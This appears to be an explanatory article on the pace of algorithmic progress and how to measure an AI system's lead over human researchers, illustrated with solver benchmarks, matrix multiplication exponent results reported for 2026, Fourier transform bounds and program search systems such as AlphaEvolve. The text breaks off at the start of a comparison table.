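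Grace compared chess programs using a list that rates them on equivalent hardware. Rybka 4.1 was rated 204 points above Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, which gives it an expected score of about 76 per cent per game against the older version. Doubling the number of processors adds perhaps 30 to 60 points, so the newer software improved play by as much as three to seven doublings would, or very roughly 10 to 100 times more computing power. Nearly all of this gain came in one jump in 2008, with a new version of Rybka. Over the preceding decades, the best programs had improved fairly steadily by about 50 points a year, with around half of the gain coming from hardware.

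### What a lead in years is worth

The formula that converts a gain factor into a lead in years can also convert a lead into a gain factor, if the field's rate of improvement is known. A 20-year lead corresponds to a factor of 6.7 in a field whose algorithms improve by 10 per cent a year, and to a factor of about a million in a field whose algorithms double in speed every year.

SAT solving is one of the fields where algorithms have improved slowly. The middle of Grace's range is 10 per cent a year, which would make solvers about 6.7 times faster after 20 years. The contest between old and new solvers suggests a somewhat larger gain, because new software helped as much as a new computer did. Koch and colleagues found that computers of roughly those ages differed in speed by a factor of about 20. If the same factor holds for SAT solvers, the software improved by about 16 per cent a year.

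Mixed integer programming solvers have improved much faster, by some measurements. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that they doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, on a benchmark of 1,892 problems with the hardware held fixed. At that rate, a 20-year lead would make a solver about 360,000 times faster. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a similar estimate, a 780,000-fold speedup between 1991 and 2015.

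| Field and measurement | Yearly improvement | 5-year lead | 10-year lead | 20-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median textbook problem, 1,000 items | 6% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| SAT solvers, middle of Grace's range | 10% | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 6.7 times |
| Mixed integer solvers, Koch and colleagues | 22% | 2.7 times | 7 times | 50 times |
| Mixed integer solvers, doubling every 13 months | 90% | 24 times | 600 times | 360,000 times |

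The last two rows describe the same field, yet a 20-year lead is worth 7,000 times more in one than in the other. One reason is that only the higher rate includes the 1990s. Another is how speed-ups were measured. According to Grace, who relied on speed-ups between successive versions, a solver called CPLEX roughly doubled in speed each year between 1991 and 2007, for a total factor of 65,536. Koch and colleagues cite Lodi's direct comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions, which found an average speed-up of only 68 times, or 30 per cent a year.

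Time limits probably explain much of this disagreement. In the same study, the 1991 version solved only 15 per cent of 1,852 problems within about eight hours, while the 2007 version solved 67 per cent. When a program runs out of time, its full running time is unknown, so a direct comparison can greatly understate the gain. A company whose problem the old version could never finish gained far more than a factor of 68. Problems that solvers already finish quickly tend not to get much faster, so a company with an easy problem may have gained almost nothing.

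The formula also assumes that people keep improving the algorithm throughout the lead. An inventor who was 20 years ahead on the maximum subarray problem in 1977 would have had the trillionfold gain on a list of a million numbers. By 1983, the same lead would have given at most a constant-factor gain.

### Many small steps or a few large jumps

Robin Hanson thinks algorithms improve through many small steps, so no inventor gets far ahead of the others. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?* he notes that algorithms have improved at about the same rate as hardware. He finds this odd because huge companies develop hardware in a highly coordinated way, while algorithms come from "many small artisans who watch and copy each other". He suspects a common cause. *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* says that one AI team could jump far ahead if it found a single large improvement, but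 that research on innovation usually finds most of the value in many small ones. According to MIRI's announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, Hanson had seen an early draft of Grace's report, so his observation about the rates is not independent evidence for her estimate.

The history of solvers supports him on several points. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) finds that their progress came from decades of incremental improvements to many components, rather than from any single technique. Newcomers have also caught up with the leaders quickly. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists solvers that Chinese companies have launched since 2019, some of which already rank among the top performers. Chess programmers copy each other too. Robert Houdart, whose program Houdini was the strongest in the world in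 2013, told an interviewer that he took many of his techniques from two open-source programs.

Even so, averages can hide large differences between solvers. Koch and colleagues recall that in the first tests for the 2010 edition of a standard collection of problems, the three main commercial solvers were about equally fast on average. On individual problems, however, the fastest was up to 1,000 times faster than the slowest, and which solver was fastest depended mostly on the problem.

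It is harder to judge how much progress in algorithms depends on hardware. Faster computers let people test more ideas and tackle larger inputs, where better algorithms help most. If faster computers drove the progress in algorithms, a brilliant inventor with ordinary computers would not get far ahead. But even on the computer from 1999, the solvers of 2016 and 2019 raised the number of solved formulas from 87 to 124, so many of the later ideas would have been useful in 1999. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone could have found those ideas without two decades of faster computers for testing.

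The opposing reading is that the record shows how fast people searched, and that there was more to find. The best evidence for it is a chart described in *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), in which one new version of a mixed integer solver is almost ten times faster than the version before. The developers had added cutting planes, extra constraints that rule out fractional solutions without excluding any whole-number ones. The chart's label for this jump is "Mining Theoretical Backlog", because much of the theory already existed. A more thorough inventor could have achieved most of that tenfold gain earlier. Often, few people were searching. Grace notes that individuals, pairs or university groups wrote most Go programs, and warns that past rates may be a poor guide to what more productive AI researchers would achieve.

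Slow progress alone doesn't show that there was little to find, because it can also mean that few people looked. Matching lower bounds show that no better growth rate was possible for some families of problems, but 3SUM turned out to have a slightly lower exponent after decades in which none was known.

Both readings fit the data partly because averages turn jumps into smooth curves. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and each year a new idea makes five of them 1,000 times faster and leaves the other 95 unchanged. The geometric mean speed then rises by a steady 41 per cent a year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* partly attributes the smooth progress of solvers to this kind of averaging. Koch and colleagues describe a similar pattern in individual problems, which typically become solvable through a better algorithm and then get faster more gradually.

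The choice of what to count has a similar effect. Sherry and Thompson record only changes in the growth rate, so they capture occasional jumps but miss the tuning in between. Koch and colleagues average speed-ups only over problems that the old solvers could finish, which excludes the problems with the largest jumps.

Small improvements can still produce a large lead. About 393 improvements of 1 per cent each compound to a 50-fold gain, equal to two decades of progress in mixed integer programming. Human inventors stayed close together because they worked at similar speeds and copied each other. A company whose AI found 20 years' worth of small improvements in one year, and kept them secret, would be far ahead even without a breakthrough. If its rivals could copy the improvements or had similar AI systems of their own, Hanson's conclusion would still hold.

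### The bias towards problems known for progress

People tend to measure progress where they have already noticed it. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, by Sherry and Thompson, recounts a favourite example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000. In 2010 a council of advisers to the US president cited the case to support the claim that algorithms had vastly outpaced hardware in many areas. Sherry and Thompson object that one case cannot support such a general claim, and Grace thinks Grötschel very likely chose it for its large speed-up.

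Later results for linear programming show that the example can be misleading. An inventor with a 15-year lead in 1988 would have had a gain factor of 43,000 on Grötschel's model. In 2001, a lead of almost 20 years would have given a factor of only about 9 on the problems Koch and colleagues tested.

Grace's remedy is to trust competitions and plans made in advance more than retrospective accounts, but benchmarks are also biased. Koch and colleagues point out that developers tune their solvers to well-known benchmark collections, which exaggerates progress. But users avoid writing models that current solvers cannot handle, so the collections contain too few of the problems that a much better algorithm would make solvable. Textbooks favour heavily studied problems. For AI training, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could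 change the estimates by close to a factor of ten.

Overestimating how fast people improve algorithms makes an AI's lead in years seem to be worth too large a speedup, and makes a given speedup seem to be worth too few years. Suppose people make an algorithm 10 per cent faster each year, but a study of famous successes suggests that they double its speed each year. A 20-year lead would then seem to make the AI's algorithm about a million times faster, when it would actually make it 6.7 times faster. If an AI made the algorithm ten times faster, it would seem to be 3.3 years ahead of people, when it would actually be about 24 years ahead.

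## Matrix multiplication from Strassen to the machine results of 2026

Matrix multiplication is a heavily studied problem on which people and AI systems can be compared. A matrix is a table of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices combines every row of the first with every column of the second, multiplying the matching entries and adding up the n products. Each of the n² entries in the result takes n multiplications, so the method takes n³ in total. Most of the computation in neural networks is matrix multiplication, and computer graphics and scientific simulations also rely on it.

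### Strassen's seven multiplications

The schoolbook method needs eight multiplications for two 2-by-2 matrices. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. If the first matrix has the rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has the rows (e, f) and (g, h), the seven products are:

- M₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- M₂ = (c + d)e
- M₃ = a(f − h)
- M₄ = d(g − e)
- M₅ = (a + b)h
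- M₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- M₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

Adding and subtracting these products gives all four entries of the result. The top-right entry, for example, should be af + bh. The sum M₃ + M₅ is af − ah + ah + bh, and the two ah terms cancel.

The letters can also stand for whole matrices. A 4-by-4 matrix splits into four 2-by-2 blocks, so Strassen's scheme multiplies two such matrices with seven block products of seven multiplications each, or 49 instead of 64. Each further doubling of the side multiplies the count by seven, so matrices with n = 2ᵏ rows take 7ᵏ = n^(log₂ 7) ≈ n^2.807 multiplications. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives the example of 1,024 rows, where the count falls from 1.07 billion to 282 million.

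Strassen's scheme saves one multiplication but needs more additions. It originally used 18 additions and subtractions, compared with four in the schoolbook method, and cp4space (2022), a mathematics blog, notes that others later reduced the 18 to 15. The extra additions don't change the exponent, because when the side of the blocks doubles, adding two of them takes four times as many steps, while the number of multiplications rises sevenfold. On small matrices, though, the extra additions can take more time than the scheme saves by avoiding a multiplication.

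Researchers write ω for the lowest exponent that algorithms can get arbitrarily close to. Any algorithm has to write out n² entries, so ω cannot be less than 2, and until November 2026 nobody had credibly claimed to prove a higher lower bound. Many researchers expected ω to be exactly 2.

Even for tiny matrices, the minimum number of multiplications is hard to determine. In 1971 researchers proved that 2-by-2 matrices need seven. The best known scheme for 3-by-3 matrices, from 1976, uses 23, but the best lower bound that holds in every number system is only 19. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*, an October 2026 preprint that also recounts this history, claims to prove that 23 is the minimum in the system whose only numbers are 0 and 1.

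### The human records and the limits of their method

Strassen also devised the "laser method", which is behind most later records. Quanta Magazine (2024) dates it to 1986 and credits it with an exponent of 2.48. The method starts from an identity that takes little computation and contains several small, overlapping matrix products. Repeating the identity many times increases the saving, but also the overlap. Setting some of the variables to zero removes the overlaps and leaves independent matrix products, whose number and sizes determine a bound on ω.

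In 1987, Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd applied the laser method to a better identity and lowered the bound on the exponent to below 2.3755. Almost all later progress came from using the same identity with less waste. Davie and Stothers (2013), in *Improved bound for complexity of matrix multiplication*, reached 2.37369. Alman and Vassilevska Williams reached 2.37286 by refining the laser method, and in 2024 they and four colleagues reached 2.371339.

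By then researchers knew that this approach was nearly exhausted. *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online list of open problems, summarises the proofs. The usual analysis of the Coppersmith-Winograd identity cannot bring the exponent below 2.3725, and even broad generalisations of it cannot get below about 2.3078. The 2024 record lies just under the first of these limits because the six researchers treated the two input matrices and the result differently from one another. Refining this approach further could not have brought the exponent to 2.25, so reaching that figure required a different starting point.

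### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind first looked for ways to multiply matrices of fixed small sizes, as Strassen had done. In 2022 its AlphaTensor system found a method for 4-by-4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications instead of 49 when the entries are only 0 or 1. Every addition or multiplication in this number system takes one logic gate, so the total number of gates is easy to count. According to cp4space, the schoolbook method needs 112 gates, while AlphaTensor's formula uses 47 multiplications and 340 additions, which is more than three times as many gates. Others might reduce that number by sharing some of the additions, but AlphaTensor was not searching for ways to do so.

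In 2025, AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best versions, found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Abraham Waksman had needed only 46 in 1970, according to Mentat, a small website, although many people repeated the claim that nobody had beaten Strassen's 49 since 1969. Waksman's method requires the entries to commute (xy = yx). Numbers commute, but blocks of a larger matrix generally don't, so his method doesn't work recursively. AlphaEvolve's method works on blocks, so it saves more as the matrices grow.

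Neither machine scheme came close to the record for ω. The scheme with 47 multiplications gives an exponent of 2.777 when used recursively, and the one with 48 gives 2.792, while Coppersmith and Winograd had reached an exponent below 2.38 in 1987. In August 2026 researchers using AlphaEvolve lowered the general record from 2.371339 to 2.371177, which saves 0.15 per cent of the work for matrices with 10,000 rows. Up to that point AI had helped people slightly improve the results of an approach with a known limit.

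### The upper bound of 9/4

In October 2026 OpenAI lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25, with a 13-page proof by an unnamed internal model. The manuscript is dated 2 October, and OpenAI published it four days later in a large release of mathematical results.

The proof starts with multiplying polynomials. The product of p + qx and r + sx is pr + (ps + qr)x + qsx². Computing each term directly takes four multiplications, but the three products pr, qs and (p + q)(r + s) are enough, because subtracting the first two from the third leaves ps + qr. More generally, multiplying two polynomials with a coefficients each takes 2a − 1 multiplications instead of a².

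Explicit identities then relate polynomial products to blocks that share one of their inputs. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) identify a way of separating these blocks as central to the proof. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the proof takes many copies of the blocks and inserts roots of unity, numbers whose powers eventually return to 1. This cancels the unwanted combinations and leaves blocks that are independent and complete.

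The model derived an exponent from these blocks using the asymptotic spectrum, a theory that Strassen published in 1988. The theory assigns each computation of this kind a set of numbers, and one computation can be turned into another efficiently at very large sizes exactly when every number in the set permits it. The proof limits all of these numbers at once, which shows that algorithms exist with exponents as close to 9/4 as desired, but it doesn't construct any of them.

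*The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* (2026) gives the relation that produces the number 9/4. For every whole number a from 2 upwards, the work of multiplying matrices with a⁸ rows is at most that of (2a − 1)¹⁸ ordinary multiplications, apart from a factor that becomes negligible when the construction is repeated many times. The resulting exponent is

18 log(2a − 1) / (8 log a),

which approaches 18/8 = 9/4 as a grows. It does so slowly. At a = 10, the exponent is still 2.88, which is worse than Strassen's. It first drops below Strassen's at a = 15, where the matrices have 15⁸ rows, or about 2.6 billion. To beat the record of August 2026, a has to be around 390,000, and the number of rows then has 45 digits.

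People quickly found other proofs of the same bound. Doğan and colleagues proved it for every field (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide), while OpenAI's first proof covered only the complex numbers. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) gives a shorter proof. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) constructs an explicit algorithm that needs only integer arithmetic and no asymptotic spectrum. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) also shows that no combination of the ingredients in its proof can get below 9/4.

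Most of the tools were decades old, which supports the view that the human record partly reflects how people searched. People had the polynomial trick and Strassen's theory throughout the 37 years in which they lowered the exponent by 0.004. But they had not found the separation of the blocks, and nobody can say how soon someone would have.

### The claimed lower bound

On 24 November OpenAI published a 111-page preprint claiming that 9/4 is also a lower bound on ω. If the claim is correct, ω is exactly 9/4 over every field, and the common expectation that ω equals 2 was wrong.

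The fullest account of the proof is by Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. The proof is by contradiction and uses element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether a list contains any repeated entries, which has no obvious connection to matrices. A network can solve this problem by sorting the list and comparing neighbouring entries. The model first derived a lower bound on the size of any such network, measured in junctions and wires, with each junction handling at most three bits. It then assumed that matrices could be multiplied with an exponent below 9/4. The identities behind such an algorithm would allow many networks for separate lists to be compressed into one, with shared table lookups and fewer junctions. Repeating the compression would eventually make the networks smaller than the lower bound allows, so no such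 algorithm can exist.

OpenAI also claims that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n, even if additions and subtractions are free. This bound is weak for small matrices. For 2-by-2 matrices it is only three, and the true minimum is seven. For 10,000-by-10,000 matrices it is 500 million, while Strassen's method uses about 170 billion multiplications. Even with the exponent settled, a 340-fold gap between the known method and the known limit would remain open at that size.

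According to Kasanmascheff, Aaronson was less surprised by the number 2.25 than by the prospect of proving any lower bound above 2 for the exponent. Researchers had tried for half a century to raise the lower bound, without success.

### What Lean and outside experts have confirmed

The upper bound is well supported. OpenAI's proof for the complex numbers has a version in the proof assistant Lean, and several groups of outside researchers have written their own proofs.

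The evidence for the lower bound is more mixed. All accounts agree that OpenAI has a Lean proof of the exponent for algorithms that don't use division. Kasanmascheff writes that the proof also covers algorithms that divide, but Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică veche* reports that the documentation limits it to those that don't. This difference matters little for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that divisions can save at most a constant factor in problems like this one, at least over infinite fields. A constant factor would matter for the claim about each particular size, which OpenAI's own release lists as not formalised.

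An audit organised by Carlos Toledo, with help from AI, ran the division-free proof through three separate proof checkers, and all three accepted it. A checker confirms that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, but people still have to confirm that those definitions match the standard meaning of matrix multiplication. As of 26 November, a search by the publication The File had found no published assessment of the proof by outside mathematicians. Some researchers already build on it with care. For example, *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic* (2026) marks the bound for particular sizes as an assumption.

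Zhi-Wei Sun (2026) argues in *Tensor Degenerations for Matrix Multiplication* that ω is exactly 2, which contradicts OpenAI's claim. The argument concerns border rank, the number of multiplications needed to approximate the matrix product as closely as desired. Such approximations determine ω as well as exact methods do. Sun claims that the border rank for matrices with 2ⁿ rows is at most 2^(2n+1) whenever n is at least 5, which gives at most 2,048 for 32-by-32 matrices. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици*, OpenAI puts the border rank at no less than the number of rows to the power 9/4, or 2,436 for 32 rows.

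The evidence favours OpenAI. Sun's bound for 32 rows alone would imply an exponent of at most 2.2, which the formally checked result excludes. It would also put the border rank within six of 2,042, the lower bound already proved for this size, so a method that nobody had found in 57 years would be almost optimal. The outside papers from November still give 9/4 as the record. Sun did publish data for reconstructing the method, so others can test the claim directly.

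### The bound inside the proof

The step about repeated entries may turn out to matter more than the theorem it helps prove. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that it implies a lower bound for Boolean circuits, the networks of logic gates that make up computer chips. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* gives the bound as n(log n)ᵃ gates for a list of size n, where a is a positive constant. OpenAI had not presented this as a separate result, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone there had noticed its significance.

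The bound is the first of its kind to grow faster than n. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) gives the previous best for unrestricted circuits as about 3.1n gates, with a recent preprint reporting 3.5n. Researchers knew that almost every Boolean function needs exponentially many gates, but they could not prove that any particular function needed more than a few gates per input.

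Zamir thinks the circuit bound could matter more than all the problems OpenAI had previously solved with AI. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that he told New Scientist, when asked about P versus NP, that if the probability of a solution had been one per cent the day before, it might now be five per cent. A separate preprint of 4 December states a bound of this type for element distinctness, but nobody has peer-reviewed it. The bound remains a claim until specialists have reconstructed the argument.

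### What the lower exponent is worth

The table shows how many times fewer operations each step in the record would save if all hidden constants were equal.

| Change in the best exponent | Matrices with 10,000 rows | Matrices with a million rows |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen, 1969: 3 to 2.807 | 5.9 times | 14 times |
| Further human work to 1987: 2.807 to 2.3755 | 53 times | 390 times |
| Human work to 2024: 2.3755 to 2.371339 | 1.04 times | 1.06 times |
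| With AlphaEvolve, August 2026: to 2.371177 | 1.0015 times | 1.002 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026: to 2.25 | 3 times | 5 times |

The October result lowered the exponent by 0.121, which saves a factor of n^0.121. This drop is about 29 times as large as the one people achieved between 1987 and 2024, but much smaller than the one they achieved between 1969 and 1987.

The lead in years is far harder to state than the October gain factor, because it depends almost entirely on which of these periods one takes as the human pace. People would have needed over a thousand years to lower the exponent by 0.121 at the pace of 1987 to 2024, but only five at the pace of 1969 to 1987. The first figure is clearly too high, because it assumes that people would have kept refining an approach that could never reach 2.25. But the second would have required a run of new ideas like that of the 1970s and 1980s,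 and there had been no such run for decades.

Hidden constants could erase the saving. Suppose the new algorithm takes C times n^2.25 steps and the old one takes n^2.371. The new one is faster only when n^0.121 is greater than C. If C is 10, the matrices must have more than about 180 million rows. If C is 100, they need more than 10¹⁶. According to a passage quoted in *What the Machine Invented*, OpenAI's proof establishes "no competitive finite matrix size", and the relation with a⁸ rows suggests that any such size would be enormous.

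The old record-holders also have large constants, so the methods to beat in practice are Strassen's and the schoolbook method. Compared with Strassen's, an exponent of 2.25 reduces the operation count by a factor of about 170 at 10,000 rows, before overhead, and the overhead would have to stay below that factor. Operation counts also leave out the time needed to move numbers between memory and processor. Modern chips handle schoolbook multiplication particularly well because it reads long runs of neighbouring numbers and applies the same operation to each. A method that combines distant entries in complicated ways loses much of that advantage.

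The lower bound is still useful in practice. If it holds, a company using AI to look for faster matrix multiplication knows that no exact method can have a growth rate below n^2.25. The remaining room for improvement is in the overhead, the hardware and special kinds of matrices, such as those that are mostly zeros.

### The Fourier transform

OpenAI makes a similar pair of claims about the discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. The fast Fourier transform, in use for decades, takes about N log N operations for N samples. In October OpenAI's model reduced the power of the logarithm from 1 to 0.9999999999999. Aaronson did not expect anyone to use that algorithm soon. In November OpenAI claimed an algorithm that brings the power as close to one-half as desired, and a proof that every exact linear circuit needs at least a constant times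 N√(log N) operations.

A linear circuit only adds values it already has, each multiplied by a chosen weight. The faster algorithm shares work between outputs, predicts many values with little computation and then corrects the errors. The model's argument for the lower bound is that a smaller circuit could produce only transforms that split into a part with few connections between inputs and outputs and a part built from a few combinations of the inputs. The Fourier transform doesn't split this way. Kasanmascheff reports that OpenAI has formalised both bounds in Lean.

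Ignoring constants, the new method saves a factor of √(log₂ N), or about 4.5 for a million samples and 5.5 for a billion. This factor grows much more slowly than the one for matrices, which grows as a power of the size. Programmers have spent decades tuning the ordinary fast Fourier transform, so even a modest overhead in the new method would cancel the gain. The lower bound does not rule out faster methods that give approximate answers or exploit signals with few frequencies.

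### Failed attempts and selection

In August 2026 OpenAI presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of generating the text that produced these results at roughly $2,000. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* takes this as the total for all ten, while the programmer Simon Willison read it as the cost of each. Willison (2026) also noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent that much on without success. Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed failures on other major problems but gave no number, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The $2,000 excludes training the model and the work of the people who helped prepare the manuscripts.

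The October release came with better figures. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, reports that OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems and published 372 results, a success rate of around 9 per cent. Each solution took about three hours of computing at the level of OpenAI's most expensive public service. If the failures took as long as the successes, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing for each problem solved, still far less than the years researchers had spent on many of them.

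The success rate depends on which problems OpenAI chose. A list of failures would show whether the model does better on some types of problem, and how many of the 4,000 problems were about finding a faster algorithm. Aaronson observes that the greatest open problems of theoretical computer science, including P versus NP, were missing from the results, "surely not for lack of trying". The three-hour figure doesn't apply to the lower bound for matrix multiplication, because OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model had been working on it since the October release, about seven weeks.

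Solutions to open problems also differ in how much they add to what is known. One of the August results was a lower bound for the permanent, a quantity computed from a matrix by a formula similar to that for the determinant. Aaronson was more excited about it than about the other nine. Two commenters on his post *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* objected that the proof applied known techniques and that stronger bounds already existed for other formulas. Aaronson asked why, in that case, the bound for such a famous problem had been stuck for decades. The proof could have used known techniques even so, because a problem can stay open when nobody with the right technique tries hard enough.

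Something similar had happened in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof. One of them, Thomas Bloom, said that to find it a person would have needed a lot of time, a willingness to bet against Erdős, the idea of moving the problem into algebraic number theory, and knowledge of a specialised part of that field. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, he credits the AI with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. The discovery was not a single lucky run, since a different model, GPT-5.5 Pro, later reproduced it within eight attempts, according to Mediafax.

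Some of the 2026 results have already failed. Xataka reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers in October because of a sign error, and the company describes its manuscripts as raw research data. Other results are under review, including OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It has a Lean proof for a slightly weaker running time, which would still refute the hypothesis. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the two researchers who proposed the hypothesis are among the organisers of an independent check.

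Another October result was an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. If the proof holds, it rules out some of the improvements people had hoped for, because the conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can guarantee better approximations than the best known ones, unless P equals NP. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks studying the proof with colleagues and gave talks to explain it.

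## Program search and its margin over human records

AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices came from a general method called program search. An AI model writes code, an automatic test (the scorer) rates it, and the system builds on the best versions. The scorer can rate human and machine programs on the same scale, so program search has produced many direct comparisons between AI and people.

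### The loop step by step

To start a search, a user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and a scorer. In one popular test problem, the program has to place 26 circles in a square, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The starting program might arrange equal circles in a grid. The scorer runs the program, checks that the arrangement is valid and adds up the radii. An invalid arrangement scores zero. The system then repeats four steps:

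1. A selection rule picks one or more earlier programs from an archive. It favours high scores but sometimes picks a weaker program, so that the search doesn't spend all its time refining one idea.
2. A language model reads these programs with the problem description and writes a changed version.
3. The scorer runs the new program and returns a number.
4. The system adds the program and its score to the archive.

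When the search ends, the user keeps the program with the highest score. Sometimes that program is the product, such as a faster routine for a chip. In circle packing, the program is only a tool for finding an arrangement of circles, which anyone can check without reading the program.

According to *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's FunSearch established this recipe. FunSearch kept programs in several separate groups, called islands, and found new constructions in extremal combinatorics, which studies how large a collection can be without containing a given pattern. People also combined FunSearch with solution frameworks they had written for past Hash Code programming contests, and the combination would have beaten the top human teams in several of them.

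AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. It uses islands and also keeps the best program of each kind, so unusual approaches stay in the pool long enough to be improved. It beat the best known result on roughly a fifth of more than 50 open mathematical problems. OpenAI later succeeded on 9 per cent of about 4,000 open problems, but the two lists probably differ too much in difficulty for a fair comparison.

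Google has also used AlphaEvolve to improve on rules and code that its engineers already had in service. One task was to find a rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres so that less memory and processor time goes unused. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve's rule recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity on average. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that carries out one heavy computation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models, and making it 23 per cent faster produced the 1 per cent saving in training time mentioned earlier.

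### Training the model during the search

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the language model never changes. Earlier attempts influence later ones only when they appear in its prompt. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, January 2026) presented TTT-Discover, which keeps training the model on the one problem it is trying to solve. It uses gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published. In each of 50 steps, the system picks eight starting points from the archive, and the model writes 64 candidates from each. The system scores all 512 and adjusts the model to make it more likely to write programs like the best ones. A full run makes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500.

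Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one exceptional program. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

log E[e^(βR)],

where R is the score of an attempt, E is the average over attempts, and β controls how strongly the best ones dominate. With β = 5, an attempt that scores 2 gets about 150 times the weight of one that scores 1. A large β makes early training unstable, and a small one leaves too little to learn from once improvements become tiny, so the system adjusts β as it goes. The selection rule also looks for exceptional results. It rates a program by the best version the model has derived from it, not by the average one, and adds a bonus for programs it has rarely revisited.

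Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested these components on TriMul, a matrix computation in the protein-structure program AlphaFold. The comparison below shows the best running time that each version of the method achieved on one type of chip in 25,600 attempts.

| Method | Best running time (millionths of a second) |
|---|---|
| Best human contest entry | 1,371 |
| Training the model and reusing earlier programs | 1,203 |
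| Reusing earlier programs without training | 2,061 |
| Training without reusing earlier programs | 5,274 |
| Neither | 5,352 |

Beating the best person required both training and reusing earlier programs. Reusing earlier programs without training is closest to AlphaEvolve's approach. Training matters less on other problems. For a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955 about splitting whole numbers into two sets, 25,600 independent attempts by the untrained model beat both the human record and AlphaEvolve's.

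Farahbakhsh and colleagues built AgentDiscover, which uses a coding agent instead of a fixed rule to select which past attempts to build on. The agent searches a database of these attempts and runs its own experiments before submitting a candidate. When it gets stuck, a fresh agent takes over with the same database but without the old agent's reasoning. AgentDiscover beat TTT-Discover's published results wherever the two could be compared, but it used much stronger models, so the comparison provides little evidence about which search method is better. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also cite a test of 30 fixed search strategies in which none was reliably better than a simple one.

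### How large the margins are

The smallest improvements tend to come from mathematics, where even a tiny gain counts as a record. In August 2026, Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* announced an arrangement of 27 circles in a square that raised the sum of their radii from 2.68535 to 2.68598, or 0.023 per cent. The old record, which D. W. Cantrell had posted on an internet forum, had stood since 2011. The agent, built on Claude, found that once the centres are fixed, linear programming can calculate the largest possible radii exactly, because two circles don't overlap if their radii add up to no more than the distance between their centres. Its solver therefore searches only for good positions for the centres.

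A much more practical result came in October 2026. Online services keep copies of the same data on several computers in case one fails. A consensus protocol is a set of rules that keeps the copies consistent by having the computers agree on the order of commands, even when messages arrive late or a computer breaks down. Researchers have worked on such protocols for over four decades. *The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes one that an AI agent designed and programmed in about 24 hours, for an estimated $199 in model use. The protocol combines and extends ideas from three published ones.

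Compared with the fastest existing protocol for each mix of commands, the new protocol reduced the average waiting time across six networks by 12 per cent when half of the commands changed data and by 33 per cent when 5 per cent did. When none did, it only matched the fastest protocol. In the tests with many changes, the new protocol took 14 per cent longer to finish 99 per cent of requests, so a company that cares most about its slowest requests might prefer the older one.

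The table compares these results with others from the same methods. TriMul and MLA-Decode are contests that the online community GPU Mode runs for chip programmers. AHC stands for AtCoder Heuristic Contest, in which hundreds of programmers compete for the highest score on a problem that usually has no known perfect answer.

| Problem and system | Human result for comparison | Gain | Cost | Source |
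|---|---|---|---|---|
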